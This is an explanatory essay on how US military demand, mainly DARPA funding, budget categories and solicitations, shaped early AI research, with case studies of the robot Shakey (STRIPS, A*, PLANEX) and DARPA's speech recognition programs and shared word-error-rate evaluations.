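# How military demand has shaped which AI capabilities get built first

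## How a military buyer can steer research

Military demand is whatever a defense ministry pays for, whether research or finished systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funding agency, provided most US support for AI research from the field's early years in the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Since 2017 the Pentagon has also become a large buyer of AI products.

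The claim to test is that military demand leads to some capabilities being built earlier than they otherwise would be. If it does, others are probably delayed, because money and skilled people are scarce.

Nuclear power shows why the order of development can matter. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a light water reactor for its first nuclear submarine. According to the economist Vernon Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the early civilian plant at Shippingport followed directly from that decision. In 1962 seven prototype commercial plants were running, with different ways of cooling and controlling the reaction. By the mid-1960s the experiments had ended and two light water designs had become the industry standard. In the 1970s, worries about safety, health and the environment stopped the industry's expansion. By then the industry had already stopped trying alternatives,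 though Ruttan does not argue that another reactor would have escaped those worries.

In AI, the capabilities that help people judge when to trust a system might be developed later than others. An army can use software that spots vehicles in drone video as soon as it works most of the time. If researchers take another five years to learn when the software fails, soldiers will have relied on it all that time without knowing when to trust it.

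Ruttan argued that the world's technology would look "vastly different" without military research and purchasing. *Review article*, an assessment of Ruttan's book, found the underlying research too casual to support such conclusions. Roland and Shiman's 2002 history of a 1980s DARPA computing program raises a different doubt. According to the online review *ARPA and SCI*, they think an agency that is tiny next to the world economy can exploit technologies as they mature, but generally cannot make one work before its time. Settling the matter would require knowing what would have happened without the military money, which nobody can observe. Most of the evidence is American because the Pentagon publishes much of its research budget line by line and posts its calls for proposals online.

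### From basic research to procurement

The US Department of Defense sorts its research and development money into eight numbered categories, which run roughly from ideas to equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) gives the official definitions. Basic research (6.1) is the pursuit of knowledge without a specific application in mind, but only in fields "related to long-term national security needs". Applied research (6.2) is work on ways to meet a defined military need, short of developing a particular system. Later categories include components, prototypes, and engineering for production.

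Procurement, the buying of finished equipment in quantity, has its own budget. Only some projects reach procurement, and those that do may become programs of record, which have their own continuing lines in the budget. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, for example, began at DARPA and became a Navy program of record.

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives the latest split, with totals for fiscal year 2026 and the president's request for 2027.

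| Category | What it pays for | 2026 total ($ billion) | 2027 request ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 6.2 | Applied research | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| 6.3 | Trial components and early prototypes | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| 6.4 | Prototypes in realistic conditions | 42.4 | 103.8 |
| 6.5 | Engineering a system for production | 36.5 | 48.3 |
| 6.6 | Test ranges, laboratories and other support | 12.0 | 13.6 |
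| 6.7 | Upgrades to systems in service or nearly so | 69.0 | 132.8 |
| 6.8 | Software pilot programs | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Separate fund | Golden Dome missile defense | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| Total | | 210.4 | 343.7 |

Basic and applied research together made up just under 5% of the 2026 total. In the 2027 request, their share falls to 2.4% and their dollar amount also falls, while the total grows by more than 60%. Over a third of that request is "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to provide outside the annual defense appropriations act. The same request has $413.1 billion for procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), which is roughly 190 times the amount for basic research.

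Estimates of the Pentagon's share of federal research and development money vary. A 2022 analysis by the Congressional Research Service put it at 41.1%, or $65.7 billion out of $159.6 billion. Less than a tenth of the Pentagon's portion went to basic and applied research. The agency's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the Pentagon's share at 50% for fiscal 2024. Some of the difference may come from changes in accounting. The White House budget office stopped counting category 6.7 as research with the 2018 budget, which lowered the Pentagon's share from nearly half, and the Pentagon began reporting category 6.6 again in 2023.

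So most of the money does not go to university AI laboratories. But the Pentagon still supplied 46% of federal funds for university research in computer and information sciences, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

### DARPA, its program managers and its calls for proposals

The Pentagon set up DARPA (called ARPA at first and in some later periods) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. DARPA describes its mission as creating "technological surprise" for US national security. It pays outside teams in universities, companies and government laboratories to show that an idea can work, and leaves others to turn the result into equipment. Its 2026 budget of $4.8 billion is about 2% of the Pentagon's research and development total, but it handles nearly a quarter of the Pentagon's basic and applied research.

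The central figure is the program manager, who defines a research program, chooses the teams and judges the results. Managers set the milestones and typically stay less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. Before a program starts, someone has to answer eight standard questions, which DARPA's *Research* calls the Heilmeier Catechism, to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Managers otherwise have a lot of freedom. In the 1980s they awarded grants largely on their own authority and met the recipients once or twice a year to review progress, according to *ARPA and SCI*. One person's taste can therefore decide which line of research gets several years of funding. Their short tenure also gives managers a reason to prefer research that will show results before they leave.

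A program manager usually reaches researchers through a broad agency announcement, a solicitation that publicly invites research proposals. FAR's *35.016 Broad agency announcement* (2025), part of the federal purchasing rules, requires the agency to describe its research interest and publish the criteria for choosing proposals, with their relative importance. Experts then review each proposal on its own merits, and the agency selects mainly on technical quality, available funds and "importance to agency programs". The Pentagon's supplement, DFARS's *235.016 Broad agency announcement* (2026), allows such calls for everything from basic research to prototypes, so relevance to the agency can count even for research with no intended application.

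For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman assembled 7,187 Pentagon solicitation documents from 2007 to 2023 and read a selection closely. In a 2024 call for faculty fellowships, the Pentagon asked for "blue sky" research but required it to relate to national security. In a call about laser sensing, the Army suggested that the work could help aim artillery. The researchers also describe a recurring pattern they call "one small problem", in which the Pentagon praises an existing method, notes that it falls short in realistic conditions, and asks for research to close the gap.

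Widder and colleagues are open critics of military funding, and they did not set out to measure how common these patterns are. A solicitation also shows only what an agency hopes to fund. But they observe that techniques such as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, appeared in the calls shortly after academics had made them prominent, so the agencies were partly following the field they were trying to steer with their funding.

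### Four ways demand can steer work

An agency can fund laboratories for years at a time, so that researchers and their students work on the subjects it cares about. It can set a shared, scored test, so that rival teams work on whatever raises their scores. It can offer a prize, which at DARPA may be as much as $10 million, to attract people who would never have written a grant proposal. Or it can promise purchases, so that companies spend their own money on research in the hope of winning orders.

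The semiconductor is the best-known case of promised purchases. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone components. Military money came afterward, and by 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development, Ruttan reports. That year it also underwrote a large transistor factory. As late as 1960, defense buyers accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales. Those orders let manufacturers learn by producing in volume, and because the military usually insisted on a second supplier, the knowledge spread to new firms. Military demand seems to have sped up the transistor's development and manufacture much more than its invention.

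Broader evidence suggests that the hope of winning a contract leads companies to spend their own money on research. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts, military and civilian, to publicly traded US companies. They found that government research contracts led firms to invest more in their own science, because a firm that proved its ability could win production contracts without competition. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, also by Belenzon and Cioaca, reports that this effect has weakened over time as the government has increasingly awarded research and production contracts separately.

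The method a military buyer uses to steer research affects which capabilities are developed later. A laboratory with steady funding can investigate an odd failure simply because a researcher finds it interesting, but a team competing for a score or a prize has little reason to do so unless the failure shows up in the test.

### Reliability, interpretability and assurance

To judge whether a military buys enough reliability, interpretability and assurance, we first need to define them. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should, including under unusual or hostile conditions. Reliable vehicle-spotting software, for example, still finds trucks in snow or under paint chosen to fool it. Interpretability is how well people can understand why a system produced a given output, whether from explanations made for users or from study of its internal workings. Assurance is evidence,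 from testing or proof, that a system will behave within stated limits.

A system may be reliable even if nobody has gathered evidence that it is, and thorough testing may give assurance about a system whose workings nobody understands. The Pentagon formally checks that a system works, before and after it reaches the troops, through a process called test and evaluation.

A military buyer might pay for too little of all three, partly because the harm from errors often falls on other people. In 2010 DARPA issued a call for a program named Mind's Eye, which was to produce a "smart camera" that could recognize actions and predict the next one. In one example, a boy carrying an object walks up to a soldier, and the system should predict that the boy will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real conflict the soldier might respond to the boy's approach with lethal force. The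 boy, who has no say in the contract, may be killed if the camera gets it wrong.

Secrecy is another reason. Classified programs took $37.2 billion of the 2026 research and development budget, close to 18%, and outside researchers cannot learn from failures that are kept secret. Deadlines are a further reason, since program managers have a few years to show results and testing takes time. The Department of War's 2027 request would cut the operational testing account by two-thirds, to $112 million.

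But a military also has reasons to pay for more reliability than the commercial market does. Its own people can die when equipment fails, and its enemies will deliberately attack the system. The solicitations partly support this. In 2017 and 2018, when technology companies were already building products on deep learning, Pentagon calls for basic research cited its "crippling fragility", and several barred it from proposals. A 2021 call described deep learning as offering few guarantees about behavior. Even in the Mind's Eye call, the military asked for a camera that could explain its reasoning by showing the stretches of video behind an alert.

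Widder and colleagues find, however, that from about 2020 the solicitations present AI as inevitable while still listing the same flaws. The Pentagon may have decided to pay to fix those flaws or to accept them, and the wording of a solicitation isn't enough to tell which.

### What counts as under-supply

A capability is under-supplied when there is less of it than some comparison would lead one to expect. Anyone who claims under-supply has to name the comparison, because different comparisons give different answers.

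Suppose a defense agency spends $100 million on software that recognizes vehicles and another $20 million on making that software reliable. A civilian science agency spends $5 million on the same kind of reliability work.

The defense agency spends one dollar on reliability for every five it spends on other capabilities. That seems low, but checking a system may cost less than building it, so the ratio proves little by itself. A change in the ratio over time is more informative. The defense agency looks generous next to the civilian agency, since it spends four times as much on reliability. Yet if the civilian agency's whole program comes to only $10 million, it devotes half of its budget to reliability, while the defense agency devotes a sixth. Dollars are the better measure of how much research gets done, and budget shares are the better measure of a funder's priorities.

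The remaining comparison is with the wishes of the people exposed to errors, who include the soldiers who depend on the system and the civilians it might mistake for targets. They could reasonably want far more spending than either agency provides. This comparison matters most morally and is the hardest to quantify. Budget documents and grant databases can help with the other two comparisons, but they do not record what families living under the drones would give up for a lower error rate.

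## Shakey and the first ARPA laboratories, 1962 to 1974

Histories of artificial intelligence usually begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, a young mathematician there, had asked a private funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, to help pay for it. The foundation's officers had doubts but gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, according to the National Research Council. Employers paid for the researchers who came from industry.

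The military was already funding some AI research. At Dartmouth, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported on their work toward the Logic Theorist, a program that could prove theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. The Air Force paid for almost all of that project through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had set up after the Second World War. In 1957 McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in a military-funded electronics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The laboratory's director gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

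IBM was the obvious commercial sponsor, having sent people to Dartmouth and briefly hosted McCarthy at its laboratories. But an internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. The company kept working on checkers and chess programs and otherwise lost interest.

### ARPA changes the scale

In 1962 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He argued that AI was central to the agency's mission because it was a key to better command and control, the systems through which commanders follow events and direct their forces. In practice this argument was broad enough to cover almost anything, and Licklider and the next directors funded work on problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving, computer graphics and drawing tablets.

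The sums were far larger than before. Project MAC, an MIT program mainly meant to let many people share one computer, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That was about $770,000 a year, or about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. IPTO also built up Carnegie Tech, where Newell and Simon worked, and Stanford University, where McCarthy had moved. A larger allocation in 1965 let Stanford start five team projects. Newell later said such support "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

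The National Research Council judged that for the first 10 to 15 years the leading researchers could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, repeat that judgment in almost the same words, so they add little independent support. Both accounts also rely on people who received ARPA money. The Council drew mostly on published histories and on interviews with heads of AI centers, and Richard Fikes helped write one of the best-known ARPA-funded programs. Historians still dispute how free the laboratories were, but enough paperwork survives from the robot Shakey to compare what its team offered the Pentagon with what the team built.

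### A robot for reconnaissance

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was a contract research organization in Menlo Park, California, separate from McCarthy's laboratory at the university. In April 1964 it sent the Pentagon's research director a proposal for "intelligent automata", machines that could do jobs that normally need continuous human control. Nilsson (1964), in *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)*, sorted such jobs by difficulty. Machines could already fly a drone along a preset course. Writing poetry and making executive decisions were for a later generation. The program would aim for jobs of intermediate difficulty, such as obeying spoken commands from a small vocabulary, managing a city's traffic or learning championship chess. The list also included unmanned vehicles, such as "tank-like patrol vehicles" that would gather information in hostile surroundings.

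Nilsson planned to do three years of laboratory research, then choose an application, then build a prototype. The early work would not include the difficult engineering that a usable system would need.

By 1965 SRI had put reconnaissance first. *1967*, an online history of the robot, quotes the new long-range goal of automata "capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment" between 1970 and 1980. Team member Peter Hart recalls in *Shakey* (2017), by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, that Charles Rosen, the project's driving force, also wanted a test bed for combining all the separate branches of AI for the first time.

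The contract titles moved toward Rosen's version. *Shakey*, a web page from SRI International, as the institute is now called, lists them in order. "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance" began in March 1966. "Research on Intelligent Automata" followed in August 1968, and from October 1969 the titles mentioned only artificial intelligence, research and applications. ARPA sponsored the whole project through contracts with an Air Force development center, NASA and the Army Research Office, as Nilsson (1984) records in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of excerpts from the project's technical reports. Nilsson also thanks Ruth Davis, a senior Pentagon research official, for having the vision to start the project.

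Shakey got its name because it shook as it moved, according to DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*. It was a rack of electronics on a wheeled platform three feet long and two feet wide, with a television camera and a range-finder on top and wire "cat whiskers" around the edge to detect bumps. Manufacturers wanted several thousand dollars and six months for each conventional drive motor, so the team used stepping motors, which cost about $200 and were in stock. A computer in another room controlled the vehicle by radio. From about 1970, that computer was a PDP-10 with less than a megabyte of main memory. The camera's pictures had at most 240 by 240 dots.

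SRI completed one version of Shakey in 1969 and a much more capable one in 1971. The second version could take an instruction typed in English, plan how to carry it out, find its way between rooms and push boxes into place. Edward Feigenbaum, another contributor to the 2017 account, guesses that Shakey traveled less than a kilometer in total.

When the team set the project's ground rules in 1966, it decided not to do extensive research on visual pattern recognition, because it thought existing methods were good enough and wanted to concentrate on programs for planning and control. A reconnaissance vehicle's purpose is to observe, so vision would surely have come first if the military mission had been setting priorities.

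The team was also wrong about the existing methods. Hart recalls that very little usable vision technology existed, so SRI had to begin vision research after all. One result was an improved way of finding straight lines in images, the modern form of the Hough transform. Meanwhile, the team simplified the robot's surroundings to suit the camera by painting the boxes red, gray or white, choosing floor tiles without visible markings and laying a dark molding along the base of the walls. Black paint would have given better contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder.

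### Planning with STRIPS

Shakey's planner was STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. It represented the world as a set of logical statements, such as INROOM(ROBOT, R1), which means that the robot is in room R1. For each action, the programmers specified the preconditions that had to be true beforehand, a delete list of statements the action made false, and an add list of statements it made true. All other statements stayed unchanged.

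Two actions are enough for Nilsson's example of fetching a box.

| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d, x, y): go through door d from room x to room y | INROOM(ROBOT, x); CONNECTS(d, x, y) | INROOM(ROBOT, any room) | INROOM(ROBOT, y) |
| PUSHTHRU(b, d, x, y): push object b through door d from room x to room y | INROOM(b, x); INROOM(ROBOT, x); CONNECTS(d, x, y) | INROOM(ROBOT, any room); INROOM(b, any room) | INROOM(ROBOT, y); INROOM(b, y) |

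Shakey is in room R1. A box, BOX1, is in the next room, R2, and door D1 connects the rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1.

1. STRIPS tries to prove from the model that R1 contains a box, and fails. It then looks for an action whose add list would supply the missing statement. Pushing BOX1 through a door into R1 would do so.
2. It checks the preconditions of that push. BOX1 is in R2 and D1 leads from R2 to R1, but Shakey is not in R2. Getting Shakey into R2 becomes a new subgoal.
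3. Going through D1 from R1 to R2 would achieve the subgoal, and its preconditions already hold. STRIPS updates the model by deleting INROOM(ROBOT, R1) and adding INROOM(ROBOT, R2).
4. Now the push is possible. STRIPS deletes the statements that put Shakey and BOX1 in R2 and adds statements that put them both in R1. It can then prove the goal.

The finished plan is GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) followed by PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). STRIPS works out the whole plan before the robot moves. Without the delete lists, the model would show Shakey and the box each in two rooms at once.

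STRIPS could also save a plan for reuse by replacing the particular doors, rooms and boxes with blanks. This caused a bug in a saved plan for pushing two boxes to two places. If the same box filled both box blanks, the program would conclude that the box was in both places. The team fixed the bug by adding a condition to the saved plan that the two boxes must be different.

Fikes and Nilsson built STRIPS from two existing ideas. The General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Newell and Simon, worked backward from a goal through subgoals, and Cordell Green had used logical proof to answer questions by computer. Air Force and Navy research money had helped pay for the General Problem Solver, but neither idea was a response to a need for scouting vehicles.

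The method also made the robot's behavior easier to interpret. A plan was a short list of named actions, each with the stated conditions that made it possible, so a person could read it and see why the robot was about to go through a door. This required no separate research because it came with programming in logic.

### Finding the shortest way with A*

Shakey also needed routes. In 1968 Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published a search method called A* (pronounced "A star"), which ranks each place n on a map by the formula

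f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) estimates the distance from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the length of a full route through n. A* next explores the place with the smallest f, and it stops when that place is the goal. Straight-line distance is a good choice for h because no real route can be shorter.

Suppose Shakey can leave a room by doorway A, B or C, and boxes force a detour beyond A. Distances are in feet.

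| Doorway | g: distance from start | h: straight line to goal | f | Real distance from doorway to goal | Length of whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 28 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 22 | 14 | 24 |
| C | 16 | 18 | 34 | not explored | not explored |

A* tries A first, because 18 is the smallest value, and finds a route of 28 feet. It continues because B might lead to a route as short as 22 feet, and exploring B turns up one of 24 feet. The goal now has the smallest value, so A* stops. It doesn't need to explore C, because any route through C must be at least 34 feet long.

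The same reasoning works on any finite map. As long as h never overestimates, A* will find a shortest route if one exists. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved this, and also proved that A* explores as few alternatives as possible under suitable assumptions about the estimates and the rival methods. Such proofs are a form of assurance, but these came out of curiosity about search, and the sponsor's mission hardly required them. Hart recalls that the most prestigious journals rejected the paper, perhaps because mathematicians reviewed it and saw nothing interesting in proofs about finite maps.

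Within a room, Shakey's 1971 software took the first route it found, which was the one with the fewest straight legs, even if another was shorter. This saved computing and driving time. A proof based on the map could not help when the map was wrong, for example when somebody had moved a box.

### Noticing a failed step

The SRI team thought that detecting and recovering from errors was perhaps the hardest part of programming Shakey's actions. Unlike a program that only prints a plan, Shakey had to cope with wheels that slipped, boxes that slid off its push bar and a drifting estimate of its own position.

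The team dealt with these problems at several levels. Nilsson describes a table of conditions and responses for common tasks such as going through a doorway. If Shakey was in front of an open door, it went through. If it was nearby but misaligned, it lined itself up. If it did not know whether the door was open, it took a picture. After each action the program checked the conditions again, so a failed attempt usually led to another try. To prevent endless repetition, the program normally gave up on a response after three tries and handed control back to the routine that had called it.

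The software also tracked how far off its estimate of the robot's position might be. Every movement increased this possible error, and when it became too large, Shakey photographed a known corner or doorjamb and corrected the estimate.

PLANEX, the program that carried out plans, sat above these routines. STRIPS had recorded which facts each step depended on and which earlier step had made them true. After every action, PLANEX searched for the latest step in the plan from which the rest could still succeed, given the current model, and carried out that step. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed or skip one that chance events had made unnecessary. It ignored changes that didn't affect the goal. If no step would work, it called STRIPS to make a new plan.

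The team designed an experiment to show this, and later ran and filmed it. They told Shakey to block a certain door with a certain box. STRIPS planned a route through a "mystery room" whose contents were missing from Shakey's model, and the experimenters put an extra box in front of that room's exit. Shakey's camera showed that the way was blocked. A vision program measured the obstacle, named it BOX3 and added it to the model. PLANEX then kept the same general plan but filled in different doors and a different room. Shakey took the new route and blocked the door with the box.

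This was an early form of reliability. Nilsson's reports explain the mechanism and follow two tasks through, but they give no success rate over repeated runs, so it is hard to say how reliable the robot was. The tidy rooms also hid many of the weaknesses in its vision. At steep camera angles the texture of the floor tiles looked like an obstacle, and shadows and reflections could cause false alarms.

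Still, later robots copied Shakey's layered software, with error recovery at the top, according to Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award*. One of them was Stanley, a driverless car that won a DARPA race.

ARPA deserves some credit for the error recovery, because it paid for a physical machine when most AI research involved only software. Researchers working only on chess or theorem proving would have had little reason to write PLANEX.

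### The sponsor changes its mind

Lawrence Roberts became director of IPTO in 1969 and gave AI its own budget line, divided into subprograms. That made it easier for the Pentagon and Congress to ask what the money was paying for. The National Research Council found that funds for MIT, Carnegie and Stanford hardly fell, but that IPTO began to expect interim reports and more tangible results.

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, public concern that the military dominated university science led Congress to pass the Mansfield Amendment. It limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Some military support for basic research fell quickly, and much of what remained moved toward applications. Researchers who still took military money therefore had less freedom than before the law. The timing was awkward for SRI, which had just removed the word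 "reconnaissance" from its contract titles.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, surveyed the field for the British government's science funding council. He was skeptical of AI in general and especially harsh about robotics. His report raised doubts in Washington, and the Defense Department set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI program. The panel included leading AI researchers, yet it raised some of the same questions. Its findings went to George Heilmeier, a senior Pentagon research official who later became DARPA director and for whom the agency's eight standard questions are named. The National Research Council credits Lighthill's report and the panel with moving DARPA's money out of robotics and toward research with a defined mission.

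The dates don't quite fit that account. Work on Shakey ended in 1972, a year before Lighthill's report. Feigenbaum remembers DARPA's enthusiasm shifting from robotics to speech understanding and to knowledge-based systems, programs that apply rules taken from human experts. DARPA had started its speech program in 1971, so Lighthill and the panel probably strengthened a change that had already begun. SRI's series of ARPA contracts for AI ran until October 1975, and SRI did well in both of the newly favored subjects.

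In these years, the military mostly influenced the size of the field and which laboratories led it, and had much less influence on the ideas. IPTO turned a few small projects into a discipline with several well-equipped centers, at a time when IBM had declined to do anything similar. SRI won Pentagon funding for a robot scout but then put planning ahead of vision, and Shakey's most lasting methods came from what its builders found interesting. Secrecy did not hold the work back. *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972) was a talk on the ARPA-funded research, prepared for an industrial technology symposium in Tokyo. A year earlier, the team had shown the laboratory to a high school student named Bill Gates and a friend, who had turned up unannounced.

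The sponsor had more power over which subjects continued. After Shakey, SRI's AI center spent years on other subjects, and its second-generation mobile robot, Flakey, did not arrive until 1984. Private industry did not necessarily take up the work. Feigenbaum recalls evaluating a humanoid robot for a major Japanese corporation in 1993. It could walk without falling and climb stairs, but it could not plan or solve problems, although it had plenty of room inside for a computer. This is only one company's robot, described by a friend of the Shakey project, but it suggests that a well-funded commercial laboratory might have developed walking before planning.

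## Speech recognition and the shared test, 1971 to the 1990s

Speech was one of the subjects DARPA turned to after Shakey. Researchers at Bell Laboratories had been working since the 1950s on machines that could recognize single spoken digits. Their colleague J. R. Pierce thought a machine that could follow continuous speech was a fantasy, and said so in a scathing letter to an acoustics journal in 1969. He also chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that advised against the attempt. Lawrence Roberts, the director of IPTO, started the Speech Understanding Research program anyway in 1971, according to the National Research Council.

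Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anybody. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people, and that became the goal. According to Reddy in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, the system also had to accept speech without pauses between words and make fewer than 10% "semantic errors", or mistakes about meaning. It could use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. A team's results could be measured against these targets, whereas Project MAC had received its AI money with few specific objectives.

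### Rival systems and a disputed result

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to follow it with a second five-year project. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon University (formerly Carnegie Tech), SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, System Development Corporation, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN).

Most researchers thought that sound alone was too ambiguous and that a computer would also need to know a good deal about language. A member of the BBN team recalls in *Speech Understanding Research, 1974-76* that their system used vocabulary, grammar, meaning and context to make up for unclear sounds. If a word could be either "ship" or "chip", for example, a question about the Navy would make "ship" more likely. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II divided such knowledge among separate components, which shared their results through a database called a blackboard.

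Two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, tried a simpler approach. Their program, Dragon, used a hidden Markov model instead of rules of English grammar. The model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as sounds, that produce the recorded signal. It assigns a probability to each step from one state to the next and to each signal a state might produce. The computer then searches for the most probable words. "Send two trucks" and "send too trucks" sound the same, but the program chooses the first because "two trucks" is a much more common pair of words.

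The journalist Simson Garfinkel, quoted by the National Research Council, described the system as "nothing but numbers". Some of the underlying theory came from mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon.

At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy, Dragon's successor, and a version of Hearsay. BBN demonstrated its own system, but nobody tested the one that SRI and System Development Corporation had built together. Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had worked out in 1971 exactly how to run the tests. A 1,000-word vocabulary, for instance, is much easier to recognize if the grammar allows only a few possible words at each point in a sentence. Some researchers, including managers at DARPA, concluded that the program had failed, and the agency ended it without the second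 five years.

Licklider thought the program had met its main objectives but had no impressive device to show for it. Other observers blamed DARPA for imposing short-term milestones on an immature field. The trouble over Harpy suggests, more narrowly, that a numerical goal does little to settle whether a program succeeded unless the sponsor and the researchers also agree on the test.

### Heilmeier's questions

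George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from late 1974 to the end of 1977, was already unhappy with its AI researchers. In an interview for DARPA (2007), he complained that they had expected money without writing proposals or any reports he could use to judge their progress. One university visitor told him his job was just to get them the money. Heilmeier began to read every funding order before signing it, and he and his staff agreed on a standard set of questions for judging projects.

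DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives the version in use today. Slightly reworded, the questions are:

1. What are you trying to do, in plain language?
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the main risks?
6. What is the likely cost?
7. When will the work be finished?
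8. Which "exams", midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

Heilmeier recalled that the fourth question was specifically about national security. He gave the AI researchers two national security problems: identifying a Morse code operator from the way he tapped the key, and finding submarines in the wiggly lines that underwater microphones produced on paper, which some Navy specialists could do by eye. In return, DARPA would continue to fund basic research. Heilmeier judged both efforts reasonably successful, though he was describing his own bargain 30 years later.

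The eighth question has the most influence on what gets built, because a team will work on whatever is in the exam. (A prize, such as the ones DARPA later offered for driverless vehicles, has a similar effect.) A program manager who cares about reliability can put snow, noise or an enemy's tricks into the exam. But a proposal can answer all eight questions without mentioning how often or how badly the finished system will fail. Even the question about risks, in Heilmeier's version, was about the project's risks and the plan for reducing them.

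### Funding returns with an agreed test

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, as part of a broader computing program it had announced the year before. In *Emerging trends* (2017), Kenneth Church, a language researcher who lived through the change, credits the revival to Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager. Pierce had accused the field of relying on glamour and deceit to win funding, and Wayne responded by measuring everything. Church believes no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time.

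Neither side liked the idea of a shared test at first, according to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019). Skeptics in the Defense Department said that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Researchers said it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

This time DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the methods and criteria beforehand. DARPA ran annual evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards, which later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

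Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate. The scorer lines up the computer's transcript with the words the person said and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions).

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose an officer says, "Do not move the trucks north of the river", and the computer writes, "Do move the truck north of the old river".

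| Spoken | do | not | move | the | trucks | north | of | the | | river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | do | | move | the | truck | north | of | the | old | river |
| Error | | deletion | | | substitution | | | | insertion | |

The officer spoke nine words and the computer made three errors, so the word error rate is 3/9, or 33%.

The missing "not" reverses the order, while "truck" instead of "trucks" hardly matters, yet they count equally. A system that only dropped "not" would have an error rate of 11%, and so would score better than a less dangerous system that kept "not" but made the other two mistakes, for a rate of 22%. The 1971 goal, with its limit on semantic errors, was closer to what a commander would care about. But counting wrong words takes much less judgment than deciding whether a computer has understood somebody, and that must have been attractive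 after the argument over Harpy.

### The best methods spread

The tests let funders see progress from year to year. Church and Hestness report that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Many groups joined without DARPA money because they wanted to be part of the exchange. AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI all took part. When one team found a better technique, the others could see the improvement in the scores and adopt it.

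Statistical methods won, but they predated the shared tests. Dragon dated from the first program, and IBM had continued to develop statistical speech recognition after DARPA stopped paying. The Bakers joined IBM in 1975. Their program there had a 1,000-word vocabulary and took about an hour to decode one sentence. They grew impatient with IBM's reluctance to sell something simpler, left for an Exxon subsidiary, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982.

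Dragon Systems supported itself with custom projects, early products and government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. In 1997 it released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which could take dictation at a normal pace with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a rival within weeks, and the two companies together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. DARPA supplied the military with devices for use in Bosnia that translated spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian.

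The Bakers' student project took more than 20 years to become a popular product. Military money helped at the beginning and end of that period, but so did IBM's research and the steady improvement of desktop computers.

### The complaint that research narrowed

The National Research Council thought the annual evaluations might also have reduced the variety of approaches. If most teams adopt this year's best method, few are left to develop one that might be better in ten years. The 1971 program had paid for several very different systems at once, including the Bakers' odd statistical project.

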